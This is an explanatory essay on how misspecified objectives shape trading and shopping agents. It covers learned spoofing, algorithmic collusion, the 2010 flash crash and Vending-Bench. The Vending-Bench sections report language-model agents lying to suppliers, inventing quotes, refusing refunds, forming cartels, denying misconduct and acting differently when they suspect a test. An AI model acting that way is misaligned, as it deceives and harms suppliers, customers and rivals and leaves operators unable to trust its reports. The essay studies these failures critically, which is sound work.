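|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next price move | Predicting "up" or "down" correctly | The size of the move, trading costs and all later prices |
| Mark-to-market profit | A rise in the value of holdings at the latest price | Whether the agent could sell at that price, and whether it moved the price itself |
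| Risk-adjusted return | A high average return relative to its variability | Losses too rare to appear in the record |
| Share of volume | Trading a set fraction of what the whole market trades | The price, and how long the order takes |

None of them includes harm to other traders.

Plain profit rewards any gamble that happens to pay off, a fault that risk-adjusted return corrects. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, mentions a penalty on the variance of returns as one way to discourage excessive risk. The correction works only for risks that show up in the data. A strategy might gain 1% in most months but have a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. It would lose about 0.2% a month on average, yet 48% of three-year tests would show a steady 1% monthly gain and no losses. The operator, its clients and its lenders would bear the eventual loss.

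### Correct predictions that lose money

Suppose an agent predicts whether a share will rise or fall in the next minute and is right 55% of the time. If the price moves by 2 cents either way, the agent gains an average of 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.2 cents per share before costs. But buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive. If this gap, called the spread, is 1 cent, the agent loses an average of 0.8 cents per share each time it buys and then sells.

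When gains and losses are the same size, the accuracy needed to break even is

½ × (1 + cost of a round trip / size of the move).

The break-even accuracy here is 75%. Over an hour, independent one-minute moves add up to about √60 times as much, or 15.5 cents, and the break-even accuracy falls to about 53%. An accuracy score also counts all moves equally, whatever their size. An agent that gains 1 cent on the 60% of moves it predicts correctly and loses 3 cents on the other 40% loses 0.6 cents per trade on average, before costs.

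A correct prediction may also arrive too late to be profitable. Byrd's simulated market included ten agents that predicted short-term moves from the order book, the list of orders waiting to trade. When no agent was manipulating prices, these predictors lost about $1,800 per simulated day on average, while the one with the fastest connection to the exchange gained about $2,100. Byrd doesn't report how accurate their predictions were, so slowness may not fully explain the losses.

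Real trading firms spend heavily on speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews research on firms' races to trade at prices that news has just made out of date. Each firm has to pay for speed or lose to faster rivals, and in theory investors bear the cost through the bid-ask spread. Profit may be the right objective for each firm, even though the race as a whole is wasteful.

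The period over which designers score an agent also affects what it buys. Value investors buy shares that look cheap compared with what the business is worth, while momentum traders buy shares that have recently risen. Suppose share A costs $50 but is worth $60, and the gap closes by 1% a day. Share B has been rising and should gain another 20 cents tomorrow, then lose 50 cents over the following 59 trading days. An agent scored on tomorrow's price would buy B, since A should gain only 10 cents. An agent scored over the full 60 days would buy A, which should gain about $4.50 while B loses 30 cents.

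A short horizon doesn't always favour momentum. Over a few seconds, recorded prices often bounce between what buyers pay and what sellers receive, so an agent may learn to bet on reversals. When agents with similar objectives do learn to follow momentum, they can reinforce one another, because each one's purchases raise the price that the others predicted would rise. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), the Bank of England warned in July 2026 that "correlated momentum-driven positions" could worsen a fall in share prices. The warning was about investors in general, not only AI agents.

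### A profit that the agent creates by buying

*Market impact* is the change in price that an agent's own orders cause. In an invented example, an agent holds 10,000 shares priced at $50.00. It buys 1,000 more at an average of $50.03, which lifts the price to $50.05. A reward based on the immediate change in the account's value is

10,000 × $0.05 + 1,000 × ($50.05 − $50.03) = $500 + $20 = +$520.

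There was no news about the company, so the price soon returns to $50.00. The old shares are worth what they were before, and the new ones have lost 3 cents each, so the true result is −$30. The error of $550 equals the holding of 11,000 shares multiplied by the 5-cent impact. An agent with a larger holding would earn a larger false reward from the same purchase and would still lose only $30. The agent can learn to associate buying with reward through trial and error, without any concept of manipulation.

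Mark-to-market profit would give the right total if the agent also received the later loss in full, since +$520 − $550 = −$30. The agent has an incentive to make the purchase when scoring stops before the price returns, or when it gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount of 1% per period, the purchase looks profitable only if the price takes at least six periods to return. The agent can also postpone the loss by buying again.

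Several changes to the reward are possible:

| Change | Immediate reward for the purchase | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Charge an extra 3 cents per share traded | +$490 | The incentive remains until the charge reaches 52 cents, which would also stop most useful trades |
| Delay the reward until the impact has faded | None, then −$30 | If only half the impact has faded, the reward is +$245 |
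| Value shares at the price without the agent's estimated impact | −$30 | Each cent by which the estimate is too low adds $110 |
| Value shares at what selling them all would bring in | −$5 | The agent becomes reluctant to build any large position |
| Reward only completed sales | None | The agent can hide losses by never selling |

The −$5 assumes that selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by 5 cents, just as buying them raised it. Because the agent's own sales reverse the rise, a reward for completed sales removes the incentive to push up the price by buying. The agent still has an incentive to get other traders to push the price up, which is how the agents in Byrd's experiments learned to manipulate.

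In this example the operator loses $30 but believes it has gained $520, so the reward is misspecified. A fund manager who knowingly collects fees on the inflated value has a conflict of interest with the fund's investors. Anyone who bought at $50.05 also paid too much.

### The sell program of 6 May 2010

Institutions usually spread a large order over time to limit its effect on the price. One method is to trade a fixed share of the market's volume, on the theory that a busier market can absorb more. The official account of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered, centred on one such order.

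That account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. Mother Jones (2010) reprinted its central passage and named the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already volatile and liquidity was thinning, the firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), put their value at over $4 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time".

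High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales along with other buyers. Volume then rose, and the program responded by selling faster, according to CNNMoney (2010). High volume doesn't always mean that many people want to buy and hold. A contract that traders pass on six times adds six to the volume, although only the last buyer may keep it. Volume can also be high when prices are unstable. On the day of the crash, volume in the main E-Mini contract was 5.1 million, compared with 2.4 million for 3–5 May, and volatility was more than six times as high, according to *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides about the event.

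A simple calculation shows how a volume target can feed on itself. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within the minute. The program's sales then settle at

900 / (1 − 0.09*n*) contracts a minute.

With *n* = 1 this is 989, and with *n* = 6 it is 1,957. If *n* exceeds about 11, the program sells more every minute without limit. These numbers are invented, but the same feedback affects any program that counts trades set off by its own sales.

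CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, disputed that the program was to blame. It called the orders legitimate hedging, meaning protection against losses on the firm's other investments. The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales, and it did more than half of its selling while the market was rising again.

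The 5% figure doesn't show that the program was harmless. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled within a minute, its sales would be 4.5% of current trading. A small share of sales at the worst moment also doesn't show whether the program's earlier sales had already used up the willing buyers. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its figures do make it hard to blame the program for the whole fall.

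Chilton said there was "no one culprit", but also that markets "went into shock" when the program started selling. Aldridge cites later research by Kirilenko and colleagues, who found that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it. In 2015 American authorities also accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with deceptive orders. The program was probably an important cause in an already fragile market, but nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without it. CME Group credits an automatic five-second pause with bringing buyers back.

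Unlike Knight Capital's faulty router, the program followed its operator's instructions. Its objective left out the price the firm would receive, which put the firm's own money at risk, and the effect on everyone else. A minimum price would mainly have protected the firm, while a cap on contracts per minute would have limited the harm to others even when volume was misleading.

### Agents that learn to spoof

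American law defines *spoofing* as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Such orders create a false appearance of supply or demand, and the spoofer can profit if other traders move the price in response. The agent in the market-impact example, by contrast, had to pay for real purchases.

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, studied this incentive with a reinforcement-learning agent whose goal was to increase the value of an investment account. In an illustrative simulation, a manipulative strategy earned more than honest trading or holding. They note that market impact is a cost to an honest trader but a source of profit to a manipulator. However, they gave the agent ready-made manipulative actions, so their model can show when manipulation is profitable but not whether an agent would discover it unaided.

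Byrd's agent had no such action. It could buy, sell, place an order slightly below the market price, cancel or wait, all ordinary actions for a trader. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It traded in a simulation with about 1,000 other agents that reacted to the order book or to their own estimates of the share's value. The reward had no term for spoofing, but the agent learned to spoof because it was more profitable than honest trading.

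To train against this, Byrd first built a detector. He wrote a spoofing program by hand, recorded its actions and those of the other traders, and trained a neural network to tell them apart from sequences of 20 actions. The network gives each sequence a score *s* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it looks like spoofing. Byrd then used the score in two ways:

- **Reward shaping** multiplies the profit from a sale by (1 − *s*).
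- **Action reranking** adds each possible next action to the agent's recent record, calculates *s* for the result, and makes an action less likely if it would make the record look like spoofing.

| Agent | Its average daily profit | Average detector score | Average result for the short-term predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to place and cancel waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
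| With reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| With action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the trained agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the last column gives some reason for doubt. The predictors were the main victims of the unrestricted agent, and they still lost nearly 50 times as much to the trained agents as to the agent that couldn't spoof. Some of the trained agents' profit may come from legitimate use of the wider choice of actions, and some from manipulation that the detector doesn't recognise, since it learned from a single hand-written spoofer. Byrd defines spoofing in these experiments as a high detector score, which is itself a proxy that the agent is under pressure to keep low. He acknowledges that his method can inhibit only what the detector recognises.

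Reward shaping also requires a very confident detector. If spoofing earns $61,764 and honest trading $405, a multiplier of (1 − *s*) makes spoofing the worse choice only when *s* is above about 0.993. At the unrestricted agent's average score of 0.755, spoofing would still bring a reward of about $15,000. A fixed penalty larger than any possible gain would avoid this problem, but it would heavily penalize honest trading that the detector flagged by mistake. Removing the ability to cancel orders stopped spoofing completely in the simulation, but it also eliminated most of the profit.

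The unrestricted agent's results would usually please its operator, apart from rare but very large losses. Byrd thinks these occurred when someone accepted an order that the agent had meant to cancel. The agent harmed some traders more than others, and those who relied on their own estimates of value did slightly better than before, presumably because the predictors could no longer exploit them.

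### Agents that learn to hold back

Trading agents can also learn to compete less with each other. Suppose two agents have information that a share is priced $12 below its value, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. Each agent earns the remaining gap between price and value on every share it buys.

| What the two agents do | Shares bought by each | Remaining price error | Profit of each |
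|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 and 4,000 | $4 | $16,000 and $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 and 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 and $18,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $4.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Two trading agents both earn more when they hold back, but each could earn still more for one round by trading more aggressively. Economists used to think that traders needed to communicate, or at least understand each other's strategy, to keep holding back. When the agents do hold back, the price also stays further from the share's true value.

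*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a richer version of this market. Several agents learn the true value of an asset each period and choose how much to trade. Other investors trade at random or respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price by balancing its accuracy against the cost of holding inventory. Each agent's reward is its own trading profit. The agents don't communicate and don't know whom they are trading against, but in a wide range of settings they earned more than they would have by competing.

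Dou and colleagues found two routes to this result. The first occurs when there is little random trading, so the previous price shows whether all the agents held back. The agents learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price change and aggressively after a large one. An agent that stops holding back moves the price sharply and sets off a period of fierce competition, which works as a punishment although nobody designed it as one.

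When there is a lot of random trading, the agents can no longer tell from prices which of them departed from the group's strategy, but a learning error produces a similar outcome. The agents use Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action and adjusts it after every try. Suppose aggressive trading is worth 10 and cautious trading 8, and the agent starts with correct estimates and moves them a tenth of the way towards each new result. One unlucky loss of 50 lowers the estimate for aggressive trading to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The agent switches to cautious trading and rarely trades aggressively again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain of 70 raises the estimate to 16, but the agent then keeps trading aggressively and soon corrects it. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and all the agents become too cautious.

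Dou and colleagues call the two routes collusion through "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In the second route, each agent overlooks a more profitable action, yet its operator gains because the rivals make the same mistake. In both cases the market becomes less liquid and prices become less accurate. In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says when there is little random trading, the profits come mainly from investors who ignore new information, and when there is a lot, they come mainly from the random traders.

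Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say in the paper that there was no agreement or intent. They accept that the learning error might not count as collusion under a narrower definition used in earlier research. The objection matters for deciding whether anybody broke the law, but it doesn't change how much other investors lose.

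A more serious uncertainty is whether real trading agents behave this way. Q-learning with a table of values is simpler than many modern methods, and the simulated market repeats the same kind of bet. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a related result by Cont and Xiong, in which competing market makers using deep reinforcement learning settled on spreads above the competitive level. This makes the finding less likely to be a quirk of one algorithm, but that result also comes from a simulation.

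### Warnings from the Bank of England

In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, examined how AI models might threaten financial stability and warned that trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection, or amplify shocks (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

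By April 2026 the Bank was simulating herding, in which many agents sell at once and deepen a fall, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, gave a speech on AI and financial stability, *Agents of change* (2026), at a European Central Bank conference. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that she said agents could amplify volatility if they respond to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals or from those of public policy. The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient, but CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes the speech as a potential shift towards rules written specifically for AI. Jakubowski (2026) reports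 in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that in November Hall repeated his warning about collusion.

The committee added in its November assessment that harm could occur even if every agent meets its intended objective, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Suppose 50 funds each instruct an agent to sell a tenth of its shares whenever the market falls by 3%. The rule is sensible for one fund, but if the combined sales push the market down by another 3%, every agent sells again. No operator has misspecified its objective, and rewriting one agent's reward would change very little.

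How soon this could happen depends on how much freedom firms give their agents. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions and 46% used agents that act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally, not just trading. The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which studies AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

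### Intent when no person chose the trade

The American definition of spoofing depends on intent, and under CFTC guidance reckless trading does not count. Byrd suggests that an agent that learns to spoof without anyone intending it may therefore not break the spoofing rule. The operator could still face other charges, because a separate CFTC rule against manipulative schemes covers reckless as well as intentional conduct.

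European law depends more on effects. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and it explicitly covers algorithmic orders. Regulators can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, although a firm can defend a trade that had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The same learned trading pattern could therefore be a clear breach of EU law but a difficult case under US law. Britain kept a version of the regulation when it left the EU.

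Where intent matters, investigators have to look at the people who designed and ran the agent. They can examine the reward, the actions the designers allowed, the test results and what the operator did after seeing them. An operator that finds its agent spoofing in a test and deploys it anyway can hardly call the spoofing accidental. Hall also warned in a 2024 speech that heads of trading will be held responsible if something goes wrong. Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require detectors of unwanted behaviour, which firms could use to show that they had tried to prevent it.

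Learned collusion is harder to prosecute because, as Dou and colleagues explain, antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, and their agents produce neither. Goldstein suggests that regulators could instead influence the conditions that make collusion easier, such as the concentration of AI technology among a few firms and the use of similar algorithms.

Rules on testing apply regardless of intent. EU standards require investment firms to test a trading algorithm before they deploy it or substantially change it, to check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Firms must also be able to cancel all the algorithm's orders at once. In the United States, the SEC requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to limit erroneous orders and financial exposure, and it penalised Knight Capital under this rule.

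A test can satisfy such rules and still miss the failures described above. Many firms test a strategy by replaying old market data, in which prices don't react to the agent. The agent can't raise the price by buying, its orders can't mislead other traders, and rivals can't learn to hold back. Byrd used a simulated market so that other traders could respond. A replay can protect the operator by revealing a strategy whose costs exceed its gains, but a test for harm to the market needs other traders that react, including some that learn.

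## Giving a buying or selling agent its goal in words

Byrd's trading agent learned its preferences from a numerical reward for profit. A language model told to run a shop or book a flight already has habits from its training, such as a certain level of honesty or generosity, and it relies on them where the instruction leaves gaps. The instruction therefore sets only part of the agent's preferences.

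A user who tells an agent "Find me good headphones", for example, hasn't said how much extra to pay for a better rating, so the model has to decide. In the shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), ratings, prices and persuasive nudges affected the models' choices far more than people's. The models treated ratings as nearly decisive, although customer ratings are often a poor guide to objective quality. The user may therefore get the highest-rated headphones without knowing why.

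### One instruction for a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, gives many models the same instruction, which makes differences in their behavior visible. In the simulation, a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

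The instruction tells the agent to maximise its profits and bank balance, and says it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year". In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

| Model (developer) | Average final balance when run alone | Reported conduct, alone or in the Arena |
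|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers; refused to join cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers; withheld refunds; organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Invented supplier quotes; joined cartels; paid almost no refunds |
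| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |

These averages come from only five or six runs per model. Andon Labs gives margins of about $1,100 for Astra and $2,100 for Opus 5, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

Andon Labs first reported this pattern in a Claude model in February 2026, with Opus 4.6. According to Claude World, an unofficial site, Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that firm, and got a 40% price cut. In fact, it had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in the Arena, the model sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

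Three months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by the newer model. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. It also earned much less. Its honesty may have contributed to this, but there were other causes too. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 did, perhaps partly because it was unwilling to bluff.

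Opus 5 set a new record in July with a balance of $11,182 in runs where it operated alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) wrongly attributes that figure to the competitive version. In the July Arena round, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with other agents, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one.

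In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of the three models colluded but all three deceived suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. Grok wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw.

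### How much the misconduct earned

Refusing refunds saved little. TechRepublic reports that over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover the same games, Opus 5 paid about $108 less per game than Sol, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance. Opus 4.6 had claimed in its review of the year that avoiding refunds saved hundreds of dollars, but even that would be a modest part of its $8,018 balance.

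Lying to suppliers could be worth more. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had been refused a discount to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that false price, saving it about 26% per can.

Astra's results show that a model can earn the highest balance without lying, but lying might still help a weaker negotiator. Opus 5.5 lied and still earned less than Opus 5, but the two models differ in many other ways. A direct test would run the same model with and without an instruction to tell suppliers the truth and compare the balances.

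The instruction is still misspecified for most real operators, even if the misconduct brings in some extra money. A shop owner who read these emails would probably want to change the instruction, because a cartel can lead to prosecution and a deceived supplier can sue. The final balance also leaves out anything that happens after the last day. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty, which may have been true in a simulation that ended after a year.

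### Price agreements by email

The trading agents that Dou and colleagues simulated learned to hold back without communicating, but language-model agents can propose a price to each other in writing. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. After Opus 4.8 agreed to coordinate prices with two other agents, it raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price.

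Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 in a separate set of business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's share.

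These agents sometimes considered or proposed collusion even after noting that it could be illegal. Early in one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, but it later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed that the agents set minimum prices or divide the products between them, which are both forms of the same offence.

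Customers and rivals have opposite interests in these price agreements. TechRepublic lists the 11 broken truces among Opus 5's misconduct, and the breaches did hurt the rivals who kept to the agreements. But customers usually pay less when a price agreement collapses. Instructing the agent to "keep your agreements" would reduce its broken promises but could make its cartels last longer, so the operator needs to prohibit the price agreements themselves.

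### Whether simulated misconduct predicts the real kind

A model that knows it is in a simulation may lie as readily as a person bluffs at poker. Andon Labs says that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in one. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, also argues in Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that models usually go through final rounds of training before public release, which makes misbehaviour much harder to provoke. His argument is less reassuring about Opus 4.6, which was a commercial release.

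Awareness of the simulation doesn't fully explain Fable 5's behavior. The model lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had lied and colluded only because nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model refused to do what others could easily detect and did what was harder to notice. That would be a problem for a real shop, where nobody but the supplier reads most of the emails an agent sends to suppliers.

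An agent can also behave better than it otherwise would because it suspects a test. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, the reason seemed to be that the simulation might penalize it, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often gave ethical reasons. An agent that is honest only to avoid penalties may act dishonestly in a shop with no visible ones.

The results are therefore fairly good evidence of what these models can do when an instruction rewards only profit and nobody intervenes, but poor evidence of how often a deployed agent would behave the same way. A real wholesaler might ask to see the competing quote, and a real customer might dispute the charge with a bank.

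### A real shop that gave too much away

The best-known real test failed in the opposite direction. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees bought from a small refrigerator and some baskets, and messaged the agent on the company's chat system. According to the instruction quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's task was to "generate profits", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

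The agent lost money. Employees talked it into many discount codes, and it gave away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, according to one of them. After that employee questioned the discount, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

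Some of these losses came from incompetence. The agent priced metal cubes without checking what they cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The discounts look more like the result of a preference. Anthropic speculates that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to customers' requests. In effect, the agent had two goals, profit from its written instruction and helpfulness from its training, and it often put helpfulness first.

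Newer models can still be too generous as well as too greedy. A later version of the experiment, in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, used one agent to run the shop and another as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In both offices, real people could spend days persuading the agent. The customers in Vending-Bench can demand refunds, but they don't press the agent for free goods as the journalists did. An operator who tests an agent only for dishonesty could miss how easily customers can persuade it to undercharge them.

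### A correct instruction and a dearer flight

In Vending-Bench, the agents followed an instruction that left out too much. An agent can also depart from an instruction that says exactly what the user wants. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Et Tu, Brute?*, using 13 language models as personal shopping agents in about 325,000 trials.

The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each asked for help with a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. The agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. In some trials it could look up the user's profile, and in others only read the user's email. The requests contained nothing about wealth, so any difference between the recommendations for rich and poor users had to come from what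 the agent found out.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every type of purchase with usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect, recommending flights that cost on average $198 more for wealthy users and insurance plans that cost $284 more per month. Most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Across models, agents given information about the user recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor users than agents given no such information.

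This needn't be a mistake if the user expressed no view on price. A richer traveller may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat. The same reasoning applies less clearly to insurance. The agents recommended plans with lower deductibles to wealthier users, although a wealthy person can more easily afford a large medical bill before the insurance starts paying. The experiment measured prices, not satisfaction, so it can't show whether the recommendations suited the users in either case.

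The instruction to find the cheapest option is clearer, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to it by recommending flights that cost $336 on average to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, when the cheapest flight on the list cost $91. Agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else, so a user who looked only at the recommendations wouldn't know that a cheaper ticket existed. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the model interpreted "cheapest" as cheap for somebody with that much money.

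Asking for the cheapest flight failed badly with Gemini, but other models followed the instruction much more closely. It cut the gap from $107 in the main results to $21 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and from $198 to $20 for Opus 4.8. Model size doesn't explain the difference, and Priyanshu and colleagues did not trace the habit to any part of the models' training.

The failure resembles goal misgeneralisation more than misspecification, because the user wrote down the right objective and the agent scored badly on it. An operator can detect this by comparing each recommendation with the cheapest option available, which is much easier than discovering that the objective was wrong.

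The study is a limited guide to real purchases. The users and their emails were artificial, each request was a single message, and every user was either plainly rich or plainly struggling, while a person's wealth is harder to tell from a real inbox.

### Wording that leaves fewer gaps

A traveller could replace "find me a cheap flight to Chicago" with something like this:

> Find the flight with the lowest total price, including one cabin bag, that reaches Chicago before 6 p.m. on 12 January. Do not spend more than $200. Use my calendar but not my email or financial records. If no flight qualifies, ask me before you book anything.

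A shop owner could write:

> Make as much profit as you can this year, after paying every refund that our policy allows. Tell suppliers only about quotes and orders that are in our records. Do not discuss prices, products or customers with competing sellers. Ask the manager before any order above $500, and do not place it without an answer.

Both versions define success, set a hard budget, state limits and name someone to ask. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

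**The budget** has the most direct support. In one set of trials, Priyanshu and colleagues gave the agent a price limit low enough to exclude about three-quarters of the options. The gap between rich and poor users fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this effect is arithmetic, since an agent that can choose only among the cheapest quarter of flights can't recommend tickets that differ much in price. A looser limit would do less. Under a $500 cap, an agent could pick a $499 ticket that costs the user $408 more than necessary. A budget therefore works best as an added safeguard alongside a clear definition of success.

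**Defining success** helps when the agent accepts the definition, as the results for "cheapest" show. It can also do harm if the definition is too narrow, as with the contractor's bonus for punctuality. Vending-Bench tells agents exactly how it measures success, and they still neglected whatever the bank balance didn't record. "Profit after paying every refund that our policy allows" is a better measure than "profit", because refusing a valid refund no longer raises the score.

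Some indirect evidence supports **stated limits**. TechRepublic describes a test called the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which language models managed other AI agents. An explicit instruction not to coerce those agents reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. Coercion differs from price-fixing, though, and Fable 5's reversal suggests how a limit can fail. A model instructed not to fix prices can label its plan "market stabilisation". The shop owner's version names the conduct, discussing prices with a competitor, which leaves the agent less room to relabel it.

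A limit on information works better if the user can enforce it. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked financial information, flight gaps of $74 to $198 fell to about $10 to $20. But blocking employment data raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, probably because the agent relied more on the financial data that remained. They did not test an instruction to ignore the user's wealth.

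Email is harder to deal with, because an agent can infer wealth from a bank's newsletter. When agents had no profile but could read the whole inbox, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as when they could read the profile directly. For Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was larger when the agent could open only two emails than when it could read the whole inbox. Gemini nearly always chose the two about money. Giving an agent less personal data is therefore not necessarily safer. The user in the example above gives the agent no access to the inbox.

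**Naming someone to ask** is supported mostly by reasoning. The July Arena round gave agents an address for reports to management, but every message received the same automatic reply, which said that somebody might or might not act on it. Nobody intervened, so the round can't show how agents behave when a manager answers. It does suggest that an instruction to ask needs a person who will reply and a rule for what the agent does in the meantime. Otherwise, an agent judged on profit has a reason to carry on without an answer.

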